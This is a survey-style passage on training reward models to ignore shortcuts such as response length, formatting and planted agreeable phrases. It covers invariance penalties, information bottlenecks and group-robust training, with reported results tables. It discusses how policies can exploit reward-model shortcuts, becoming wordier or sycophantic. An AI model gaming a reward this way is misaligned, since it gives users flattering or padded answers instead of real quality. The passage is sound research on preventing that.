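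Statistical independence needs no edited responses. It requires only that long and short responses get the same distribution of scores:

$$P(r \mid Z=z) = P(r \mid Z=z') \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed for classifiers in 2019, doesn't even require a named feature. It takes data from several environments, such as different hospitals or different datasets, and looks for a predictor that is optimal in all of them at once. For a reward model, the practical version of the method would be:

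$$\min_r \sum_e \left[\mathcal{L}_e(r) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathcal{L}_e(w\, r)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

L_e is the Bradley-Terry loss on environment e, and w multiplies every score. The penalty is zero if stretching or shrinking the scores a little wouldn't lower the loss in any environment.

### Invariant risk minimization and its record

Invariant risk minimization can remove a shortcut whose strength varies between environments, but not one that is equally strong everywhere. Suppose a reward model's only rule is to give the longer response in each pair a bonus of g points. In a dataset where the longer response wins a share p of the pairs, the derivative in the method's penalty is g(σ(g) − p), which is zero only if g = 0 or σ(g) = p. Across the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues, p ranged from 55.7% to 63.1%, so only g = 0 makes the penalty zero in all of them. If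 p had been 60% in all three, a bonus of 0.41 would also make every penalty zero, and the method would keep it.

The signal is also weak. With g = 0.39, which suits the middle dataset, the squared derivative is about 0.0002 on each of the other two. A developer would need a very large λ and enough data to keep sampling noise from hiding such small differences.

Invariant risk minimization has a poor record in classification. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proved that, in a linear setting, models trained with it can keep using shortcuts unless there are more environments than shortcut dimensions. The paper also showed that, when the test data differ from the training data, nonlinear models trained this way may do no better than ordinarily trained ones. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared this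 and other methods with carefully tuned ordinary training on image benchmarks, and found that none was clearly better.

For reward models, the natural environments would be annotators or source datasets. None of the reward-model methods below uses this penalty or treats annotators or datasets as environments in its experiments. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) mention invariant risk minimization as a precedent but note that preference data rarely come with labels for the shortcuts. Environment labels would be easier to get, since developers know which dataset each pair came from. But datasets also differ in what makes an answer good, so a penalty on everything that varies between web search questions and programming questions could remove some of the reward for real quality along with the length bonus.

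### Why independence is not enough

Wang and colleagues derive the independence condition from a causal diagram. In the diagram, the part of the text that length doesn't affect is also independent of length, so a reward model that uses only this part gives scores that are independent of length. They state that independence is only a necessary condition for counterfactual invariance.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose quality Q and length L are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5 because longer answers tend to contain more. The table compares two possible scores.

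| Score | Correlation with length | Effect of adding 1 standard deviation of padding | Pairs ranked correctly by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Q − 0.5L | 0 | −0.5 | 83% |

The score Q − 0.5L is independent of length, yet it penalizes long answers whether the length is padding or justified. The score Q does not use length at all but fails the independence test. So when a feature is partly informative, independence isn't even necessary for counterfactual invariance, because the diagram's assumption no longer holds. Enforcing independence in this example misranks one pair in six. If the correlation between quality and length were 0.8, it would misrank about 30% of pairs.

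The penalty can also fail if it compares responses to different prompts. A reward model could avoid the penalty by lowering all its scores on prompts that call for long answers, while still preferring the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied a length correction.

### ODIN's separate length head

One of the earlier methods of this kind is a simple one for length alone. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two linear output heads on the same internal features, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The sum of the two heads has to fit the preference labels, and an additional loss term separates them:

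$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

Here ρ is the correlation within a training batch and L is the number of tokens. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head is perfectly correlated with length and the quality head is uncorrelated with length. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head. The method needs only ordinary preference pairs and token counts.

Chen and colleagues compared policies' win scores at each response length, which is sensible because the judge may favor longer answers. At a given length, policies trained with ODIN did better than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs could also use length penalties and reward clipping and had a larger search over settings. Later comparisons were less favorable to ODIN, and its policy did badly in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

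A zero correlation between the quality head's score and answer length rules out only a linear relationship. A quality head that favored medium-length answers over both short and long ones could still pass this test.

### Matching the distributions of scores

Wang and colleagues penalize any difference in distribution. They sort responses into M bins by the shortcut feature, such as length, and add the following to the Bradley-Terry loss:

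$$\lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

P_m(r) is the distribution of scores in bin m. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average of a function under two distributions and takes the largest difference over a set of smooth functions. With a suitable set, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it also detects the preference for medium length that a correlation misses. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. Long responses can then score higher overall if labelers chose them more often, as long as length doesn't affect scores within either group.

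In their sycophancy experiment, they trained Llama-3 8B with PPO on data in which "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

The drop may be smaller than it looks. A policy that used the phrase in about 97% of its answers to every prompt would also score roughly 20% on this measure. The prompt template also suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment tests whether a reward model can unlearn a stock phrase, which is easier than learning not to agree with a user who is wrong.

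A second experiment, on product, restaurant and film reviews, is a better test of whether training for invariance lowers accuracy. The researchers filtered the training data so that positive sentiment was correlated with a particular concept, such as food, and trained policies to classify sentiment. The table averages the results over the three concepts in each dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the size of the concept's effect on predictions, ideally zero.

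| Reviews | Measure | Ordinary | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Accuracy | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Amazon | Accuracy | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 |
| Amazon | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |

The conditional penalty had the lowest bias on all three datasets, so a developer who measured only bias would have chosen it each time. But on IMDB it lowered accuracy to close to 50%, the level of guessing. Under Lamparth and colleagues' definitions, that is an overcorrection or worse, depending on whether other shortcuts shifted.

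Wang and colleagues report that, after PPO, their method achieved a better trade-off between win rate and response length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They also found that stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter responses higher, which they interpreted as less length bias. If the trend continued far enough, though, the model would become biased toward short responses.

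### Several shortcuts at once

Ye and colleagues call their method PRISM and describe it in terms of kernels that don't change when someone edits a shortcut. In practice, the loss compares measured shortcut features:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho(r, \phi_j)^2$$

Δ is the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and φ_j is the jth shortcut feature. K lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut features. Subtracting K requires a larger gap on such pairs, where the shortcuts can't explain the label, and so gives these pairs more weight in training. This effect must be small, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, which limits the increase in a pair's gradient to at most about 10%. Most of the method's effect probably comes from the other term, which penalizes the correlation between the score and each feature across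 a batch.

The features come from simple formulas for length and variety of vocabulary, and from GPT-4o ratings for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Including helpfulness is strange because, if the penalty applies to it as the formula implies, training discourages the reward model from tracking part of what it should measure.

PRISM's results on RM-Bench clearly illustrate the weakness of pooled correlations. The correlations between score and length, tone and sycophancy were close to zero, yet accuracy was 90.6% on the Easy split and 46.9% on the Hard split, where style favors the wrong response. This 43.7-point gap is about as large as the 42.4-point gap of the ordinary Skywork model, the best of the other baselines. Formatting, which isn't among the listed features, may account for some of the gap. But two of the three Hard pairings also differ in length, so a reward model that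 was indifferent to length should have had a smaller gap.

PRISM leads the benchmark overall by 71.0% to 70.1%, but its reported figures are slightly inconsistent. The four subject scores average 73.1% and the three difficulty scores average 71.3%, although both should give the same total. Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM achieves higher win rates on AlpacaEval than an ordinary reward model, RRM or ODIN, both with best-of-8 sampling and with DPO, with responses of moderate length.

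### DIR: hiding the shortcut from a classifier

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, try to remove information about the shortcut from the reward model's internal representation. Their method, DIR, trains a small classifier q to look at the difference between the representations of the chosen and rejected responses and guess a label b, such as whether the chosen response is the longer one. The reward model then minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times this term, averaged over a batch of B pairs:

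$$\log q(b_i \mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \log q(b_j \mid H_i)$$

H_i is the representations of pair i. The term measures how much better the classifier predicts the pair's own label than labels taken from random pairs. If the classifier is accurate, the average is an upper bound on the mutual information between the representation and the shortcut. Mutual information is zero only when the two are independent. Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the reward model, so that the average can't fall just because the classifier is outdated.

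DIR uses differences within a pair, so a constant added to every score on a prompt cancels out. This is a clear advantage over the pooled penalties, but it also makes the pooled correlation a poor way to evaluate DIR. On RM-Bench, that correlation fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Some of the remaining correlation could come from differences between prompts, which DIR is not designed to remove, and some from real differences in quality.

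The policy results are more informative. After PPO from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the DIR policy won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions. Its answers to those questions averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. Its mean accuracy on nine benchmarks was 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the starting model. Most of that gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%; the average on the other eight benchmarks rose by 0.9 points. PPO on general instructions is very unlikely to have taught the policy that much trivia, so a change in how it formats answers seems a more likely cause.

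Li and colleagues also trained a policy with an explicit penalty of 0.001 points per token. Its average fell to 61.4%, and its accuracy on grade-school math dropped from 83.9% to 76.0%. This supports the suspicion that the harm Lamparth and colleagues found arises partly because length penalties are crude, and that removing the bias during reward-model training does less harm.

DIR reduced the reward model's preference for bold text from 89.0% to 51.2% and for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%, where 50% is neutral. Deleting the biased examples reduced these preferences about as much, but DIR gave higher RewardBench accuracy.

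Unlike most others, Li and colleagues targeted two shortcuts together. They inserted "Yes, you are right." in 40% of a preference dataset, usually in the chosen response, and trained reward models to ignore length, the phrase, or both. The last column of the table gives accuracy when the phrase opens the worse response.

| Shortcuts targeted | RM-Bench Hard accuracy | Correlation of score and length | Accuracy with misleading phrase |
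|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 0.48 | 82.6 |
| Length | 44.3 | 0.42 | – |
| Phrase | – | – | 88.6 |
| Both | 46.9 | 0.44 | 84.4 |

Targeting both shortcuts weakened the correction for each. The gain on the misleading phrase shrank from 6.0 points to 1.8, though it shrank much less when 80% of the data contained the planted phrase. Because of the blank cells, this comparison can't show whether removing one shortcut made the reward model rely more on the other, for example whether removing length alone made it more susceptible to the phrase.

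### InfoRM and CausalRM: no named shortcut

All of these penalties need a list of shortcuts, and no such list would have contained goblins. InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the list by limiting how much information the reward model can use. It converts the internal representation h into a random code z and adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid h)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

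The penalty applies to every bit of information in the code, so the reward model should keep only what helps it predict preferences, which includes shortcuts. Li and colleagues object that the method puts no explicit constraint on the biased features, and a bottleneck is particularly unlikely to discard an unwanted trait that correlates with quality. Length also takes very few bits to encode, so a tight bottleneck might even preserve it over a subtle judgment of correctness.

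Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend this idea with two codes. Their method, CausalRM, has a "causal" code of 128 numbers that feeds the reward head and a "non-causal" code of 512 numbers that doesn't. The full loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c \mathrm{KL}_c + \lambda_n \mathrm{KL}_n + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2 - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

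L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss on scores from the causal code. The two KL terms limit the information in each code, and the reconstruction term requires both codes together to preserve the original representation. L_adv is the Bradley-Terry loss of a second head, the adversary, which predicts the preference from the non-causal code.

The adversary trains through gradient reversal. A layer between the non-causal code and the adversary passes values forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. The same update therefore makes the adversary better at predicting preferences and the code less useful for predicting them. Training this way took 6.5 hours, compared with 6.2 hours for an ordinary reward model.

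It isn't obvious why this should remove shortcuts. The adversary pushes information that predicts the labels out of the non-causal code, and the preference loss pulls it into the causal code. If length predicts the labels, both push length toward the reward head, and only the information limit on the causal code counteracts them. Gradient reversal would normally remove length by training the adversary to predict length from the code that the reward head uses, which is closer to what DIR does.

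The ablations are inconclusive. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the adversary helps, but this doesn't show how. Removing the split between the codes lowered accuracy by similar amounts, but the results reported for that version are identical to those for InfoRM, which used an information bottleneck weight of 0.1 instead of CausalRM's 0.001. If both rows come from the same model, the comparison changes the bottleneck weight as well as the split, and Yang and colleagues found that even a weight of 0.01 lowered CausalRM's accuracy.

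### CausalRM's length test and the meaning of a flat curve

Yang and colleagues tested how reward varied with length on math problems. They sorted the chosen responses, which are correct solutions, by length into equal-sized groups and calculated the average normalized reward in each. A reward model that ignores length should give each group about the same average. The standard deviation of the group averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the distribution-matching penalty, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.14 for the version without the split. The baseline models tended to score longer solutions lower, so CausalRM removed a penalty for length rather than a bonus.

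Using only correct solutions is a good choice because differences in correctness then can't create or hide a relationship between length and score. Within this set, CausalRM's average score barely depends on length. Its accuracy also rose from 67.9% to 70.1% on the main math tests, so it didn't remove the dependence on length by ignoring content, as a reward model that gave random scores would.

The curve is still weak evidence about how the score changes when someone lengthens a particular solution. Long solutions mostly belong to hard problems, so the groups contain different prompts, and a constant shift in score on hard problems could flatten the curve by itself. Averaging can also hide opposite biases. If a reward model adds half a point for length on algebra and subtracts half a point on geometry, the curve may be flat while the policy learns to write longer algebra solutions and shorter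 geometry solutions than it should. The test doesn't cover wrong solutions, where a bonus for length would do the most harm, or the much longer responses a policy might produce after optimization.

Yang and colleagues ran an editing test on the answer instead of the length. They replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one and left everything else alone. CausalRM lowered its score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model and 29.1% for InfoRM. This is strong evidence that CausalRM is more sensitive to the final answer. Adding padding instead of a wrong answer would have directly measured counterfactual invariance to length.

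### CausalRM's sycophancy test

In their sycophancy experiment, Yang and colleagues first trained the underlying language model to use the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" often. They then added the phrase to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the test data, they added it to both chosen and rejected responses with a probability of 30%.

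| Reward model | Accuracy with clean data | Accuracy with planted phrase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6 | 59.2 | −11.4 |
| InfoRM | 70.8 | 66.8 | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 | −1.7 |

If the phrase appears independently in each test response, exactly one response has it in 42% of pairs. A reward model that always preferred the response with the phrase would get half of those pairs right. If it were as accurate on the remaining pairs as the ordinary model trained on clean data, its total accuracy would be about 62%. The ordinary model trained on the planted data scored below that, so the planted data seem to have also made it worse at judging content. CausalRM scored far above 62%, so it must mostly ignore the phrase.

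However, the phrase isn't really sycophantic, because it doesn't agree with the user about anything and means the same after every prompt. If a reward model ignores it, that is good evidence that the model resists a fixed piece of text, but hardly any evidence that it resists flattery or agreement with false beliefs, which depend on what the user said.

Both tests score fixed responses, but CausalRM was also used to train a policy with PPO. That policy solved 74.0% of the main math problems, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with an ordinary reward model. GoalRM, which doesn't separate out shortcuts, reached 72.5%, so it is hard to attribute CausalRM's gain to invariance. In open-ended dialogue, a language-model judge preferred the CausalRM policy's answer in 54.8% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 12.1%. These results suggest that true reward rose, but they don't show whether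 the policies became wordier, more confident or more agreeable.

InfoRM's policy solved 48.0% of the math problems, down from 66.9% before PPO. Yang and colleagues traced this drop to solutions that broke off or lacked the required final-answer format. InfoRM did much better in dialogue, so the drop may be specific to this task and these settings.

### Rewarding what depends on the prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from what should count instead of what shouldn't. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response alone, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. A response that addresses the prompt should allow a good reconstruction, while habits of style should average out across the four. The reconstruction error s enters the preference loss as follows:

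$$-\log\sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

The subscripts c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses. When the chosen response has the lower error, the extra term is negative and the reward model has to learn a larger score gap. When the chosen response has the higher error, the pair has less influence on training.

The decoder's error was lower for a good response than for its restyled version 87.7% of the time, but it distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones no better than chance. So the error indicates unnecessary restyling but almost nothing about which answer people prefer. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, and best-of-N selection gave shorter responses with higher length-controlled win rates.

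A safe refusal can look off-topic next to a harmful answer, so Lu and colleagues had to switch the term off when the chosen response's error was much higher. Sycophancy may also be a problem, because an answer that repeats the user's false belief probably makes the prompt very easy to reconstruct.

### When quality and shortcut can be separated at all

Every method here assumes that the data contain enough information to distinguish quality from the shortcut. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is true under certain conditions. The paper assumes that hidden factors generate the text through an invertible function, so one could in principle recover the factors from the text. Some of these factors depend on the shortcut, and the rest are independent of it.

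If the developer can measure the shortcut, the main requirement is that any event involving the shortcut-related factors has a different probability for at least two values of the shortcut. A model that reproduces the distribution of the data then recovers the factors that are independent of the shortcut, up to an invertible transformation, so no information about them is lost.

This guarantee has a drawback when the shortcut is partly informative about quality. It only ensures recovery of the factors that are independent of length. If detail makes answers both better and longer, it isn't independent of length, so a reward model built on the recovered factors would give no credit for detail.

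If the shortcut is unknown, Ng and colleagues rely on differences between labelers. Their method recovers the factors that all labelers share, provided that each labeler's reward is a linear function of some of the factors and that labelers vary enough in how they weigh them. The shared factors are the quality factors only if every labeler cares about all aspects of quality and no shortcut influences every labeler. A shortcut that influences every labeler is mathematically indistinguishable from quality, just as invariant risk minimization keeps a length bonus that is the same in every dataset. The preference for lists and bold text may be close to such a shortcut, since Zhang and colleagues found it in both human labelers and GPT-4.

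The experiments cover only the case where the developer can measure the shortcut. The researchers trained small models based on BERT and GPT-2 to separate the factors, then trained reward models on the independent ones. They varied how often the shortcut agreed with the label in the test data and recorded the lowest accuracy.

| Reward model | Planted agreement phrase | Product concept in reviews |
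|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Distribution-matching penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ng and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Separating the factors helped considerably more than the distribution-matching penalty, which left accuracy on the reviews below chance. But an accuracy of about 60% on a choice between two options is too low for training a policy, and Ng and colleagues did not train one. The separation was also imperfect on artificial data, where the true factors were known. The recovered and true factors explained 83% of each other's variance on average, so some information about quality was lost or some of the shortcut remained.

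## Training for the worst-off group of preference pairs

Group-robust training aims for a reward model that ranks responses well even on the pairs where the shortcut favors the worse response. It doesn't require keeping the shortcut out of the score, as invariance training tries to do. The idea comes from classification. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the running example of a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, where most photographs of waterbirds show water. The classifier can do well on average by looking at the background, but it then fails on the few landbirds that stand in front of water.

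Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced for neural networks, sorts the training examples into groups based on prior knowledge of the shortcut. It then minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_r \max_g \; \mathcal{L}_g(r)$$

Here L_g is the average loss in group g. Low loss on waterbirds over water no longer offsets high loss on landbirds over water.

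### Sorting preference pairs into groups

Bird photographs fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Preference pairs need only two, because the order of the two responses in a pair doesn't matter. For length, the groups are the pairs where the chosen response is longer, so preferring the longer response gives the right label, and the pairs where the chosen response is shorter, so the same shortcut gives the wrong one.

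Researchers already use such groups to evaluate reward models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports accuracy separately for the two length groups, because a length-biased model easily gets high accuracy on pairs where the longer response is preferred. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a stricter test set of 1,000 pairs in which people clearly preferred the shorter response, although the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown formatting. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points.

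A script can group pairs by length or formatting. Grouping them by flattery or agreement with a false belief requires a person or a language model to judge every response, and each mistake puts a pair in the wrong group.

### One update of Group DRO

Suppose the longer response is preferred in 600 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in the other 400, and the reward model's average loss is 0.4 on the first group and 1.0 on the second. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all the pairs, which is 0.64.

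Group DRO could train only on the second group until it stops being the worst, but switching back and forth makes training unstable. The usual algorithm therefore gives each group a weight w_g and increases it according to the group's loss:

$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\, e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_g}}{\sum_h w_h\, e^{\eta \mathcal{L}_h}}$$

With a step size η of 1 and equal starting weights, the update multiplies the weights by e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 and e^1.0 ≈ 2.72. Rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.35 and 0.65. The reward model then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, which is now 0.79. Each pair won by the shorter response counts 2.7 times as much as a pair won by the longer one, because its group has more weight and fewer pairs.

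If the losses did not change, a second update would move the weights to 0.23 and 0.77. In practice, the extra weight lowers the second group's loss, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. For a reward model that only gives the longer response a bonus, the losses are equal only when the bonus is zero. Group DRO would therefore remove the bonus whether the longer response won 55% or 90% of the time.

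### When equal losses are the wrong target

The two groups may also differ in the quality gap between responses. Suppose labelers judge only quality, and longer answers tend to be better. When the longer response wins, it might win by 2 points of quality, while a shorter winner wins by only 1. A reward model that scored quality perfectly would have a loss of 0.13 on the first group and 0.31 on the second. If the model's sensitivity to quality stays fixed, Group DRO can reduce the worse loss by penalizing length. Subtracting 0.5 points from the longer response's score makes both gaps 1.5 and both losses 0.20. The model then has a bias against long answers that the labelers never had, much like the overcorrection from matching pairs by length.

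Labeling errors are also concentrated in the smaller group. Suppose the longer response is actually better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and labelers pick the wrong response 10% of the time, regardless of length. Then 70 of the 340 pairs labeled as favoring the shorter response are wrong (21%), compared with 30 of the 660 labeled as favoring the longer one (5%).

| Group according to the labels | Pairs | Mislabeled pairs | Share mislabeled |
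|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response won | 660 | 30 | 5% |
| Shorter response won | 340 | 70 | 21% |

Even a perfect reward model would have a higher loss on the group with noisier labels, so Group DRO would keep increasing that group's weight. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that if one group has much noisier labels, the model either overfits the noise or never reaches equal losses across groups.

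Large models can also reach a low loss on every group by memorizing the examples that lack the shortcut. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* found that once training loss approached zero, Group DRO did no better than ordinary training, and both had low worst-group accuracy on test data. Strong regularization or early stopping remedied this. Reward models probably memorize less, since developers usually train them for only one or two passes over the data.

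### Methods that need fewer group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes two well-known alternatives that need fewer group labels.

Just Train Twice first trains a weak ordinary model and records which training examples it gets wrong. If the model relies on a shortcut, many of these will be examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A second model then trains on the same data with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

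This method seems poorly suited to preference data, where a reward model makes many errors unrelated to a shortcut. Mislabeled pairs are an even bigger problem. In the example above, a first model that ranked every pair correctly would contradict the labels on exactly the 100 mislabeled pairs, and the second model's training would give those pairs the most weight.

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, starts from an ordinary trained model. The developer builds a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group and retrains only the final layer on it. The assumption is that the model has already learned to detect the right features but gives the shortcut too much weight in the final layer.

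This method suits reward models well because their final layer turns an internal representation into a single score. Retraining that layer amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two representations, which takes little computing power. But retraining it can't add information that the representation lacks. Making the groups equal in size also brings back the risk of overcorrection that comes with matching.

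| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Every pair | Yes |
| Just Train Twice | None | Usually |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | Yes |

The last column matters because a developer has to decide when to stop training and how much to regularize. Making these choices by average accuracy on ordinary validation data would favor models that use the shortcut.

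### Each further shortcut doubles the groups

If the shortcuts are length and confidence, the preference pairs fall into four groups: both shortcuts agree with the label, only length does, only confidence does, or neither does. Each additional shortcut splits every group in two, so k shortcuts give 2^k groups. The table assumes 100,000 preference pairs and independent shortcuts that each agree with the label 60% of the time.

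| Shortcuts | Groups | Pairs in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,400 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |

Correlated shortcuts can make some groups even smaller. If long answers are nearly always confident, few pairs will have a longer answer that is less confident than the shorter one.

A developer could instead group the pairs by each shortcut separately, which gives only 2k overlapping groups. But a reward model can do reasonably well on all pairs where length misleads and on all pairs where confidence misleads, and still fail on pairs where both do. Leaving a shortcut out of the grouping can also make its effect worse, because a bias that the developer removes may have been offsetting it.

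Groups can also be too broad if pairs are grouped only by which response is longer, because this mixes prompts where annotators prefer longer answers with prompts where extra length is padding. Lamparth and colleagues cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that two fixes for length bias, balancing the data and separating length inside the reward model, more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators prefer longer answers. Splitting the groups by prompt type would help, but it would double their number again.

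### What researchers have tried on preferences

A literature search found no study that applies Group DRO, Just Train Twice or last-layer retraining to a reward model with groups defined by length, sycophancy or formatting. The case for doing so therefore rests on an analogy with classification. The closest work on reward models is Wang and colleagues' patterning method, which reweights pairs to meet targets on RM-Bench's splits. Other researchers have used worst-group training on preferences, but they did not define their groups by these shortcuts.

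Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply the Group DRO objective to direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They call the method GRPO, an abbreviation that usually refers to the unrelated Group Relative Policy Optimization. Their groups are mainly populations of labelers, such as different demographics or company teams, but they suggest that tasks or topics could also be used. On global opinion data, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the differences in loss between groups. They acknowledge that optimizing for the worst case can lower average performance.

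Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity to the prompt so the policy can learn to answer different populations differently. This part of the method can't carry over to shortcuts. With groups defined by length, putting "shorter response won" in the prompt would reveal which response was preferred.

*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) doesn't require group labels. It automatically divides the data into groups while training the policy and tries to reduce performance differences between them. It reports better results than ordinary PPO on assistant and summarization tasks, but it changes how the policy is trained and leaves the reward model unchanged.

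*TPO* (Jian and Yang, October 2026) gives the most direct test of how much group reweighting contributes. To make DPO more robust, the method gives more weight to groups with high losses, trains on slightly altered prompt representations, and treats a share of the preference labels as possibly wrong. The groups are six clusters of prompts and responses with similar embeddings, so they probably reflect subject or tone more than any one shortcut. The table shows accuracy on the worst group after the researchers changed the mix of groups in the test data.

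| Training method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| Group reweighting only | 76.8% | 83.4% |

Group reweighting alone made almost no difference, even though the mix of groups had changed. On the Qwen model, altering the prompt representations alone raised worst-group accuracy to 80.4%, and the full method raised it to 81.7%. On data like the training set, ordinary DPO's worst group was 9 points below its average, so there was room for improvement, but group reweighting moved that group's accuracy only from 77.8% to 77.3%. TPO keeps the group weights within a set distance of the groups' shares of the training data, which makes it milder than full Group DRO and may partly explain why reweighting had so little effect.

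### Reweighting without groups

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained reward models without dividing the preference pairs into groups. In each batch, they looked for the weighting of the pairs that gave the highest loss, then took a gradient step with those weights. DynaCF also reweights individual pairs, but according to their sensitivity to surface features.

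A radius ρ limits how far the weights can move from equality. With the distance measure used in their main experiments, ρ is the share of the total weight that can move from some pairs to others. In a batch of 100 pairs with ρ = 0.2, the worst case is that all the weight on the 20 pairs with the lowest loss moves to the pair with the highest loss, whose weight rises from 1% to 21%. A shortcut may be misleading the model on that pair, but the pair may also be mislabeled.

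They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B-it on 400,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives mean accuracies and standard errors over five runs.

| Radius ρ | Average | Difficult chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.6 |
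| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 52.1 ± 7.3 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 44.7 ± 10.9 |

The best radius was 0.2, but its average gain of 0.6 points is about the size of the standard errors. Accuracy on reasoning rose by 4.6 points, which Mandal and colleagues say they can't yet explain. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by 2.5 points, which is a larger change relative to the standard errors than the rise in reasoning.

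Performance collapsed at a radius (ρ) of 0.4 and above. This isn't surprising, because each update can depend on a single pair from the batch when ρ = 1. Results at that radius also varied widely between runs. In one run that the researchers examined in detail, accuracy was above 70% on every reasoning subset, although the average over five runs was 44.7%.

They also trained policies with a robust version of PPO. On RewardBench, a single run with ρ = 0.1 scored 52.3%, compared with 48.7% for ordinary PPO. This test only measures whether a policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, so it can't show whether the policy's own answers became longer or more flattering.

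### Evidence from image classification

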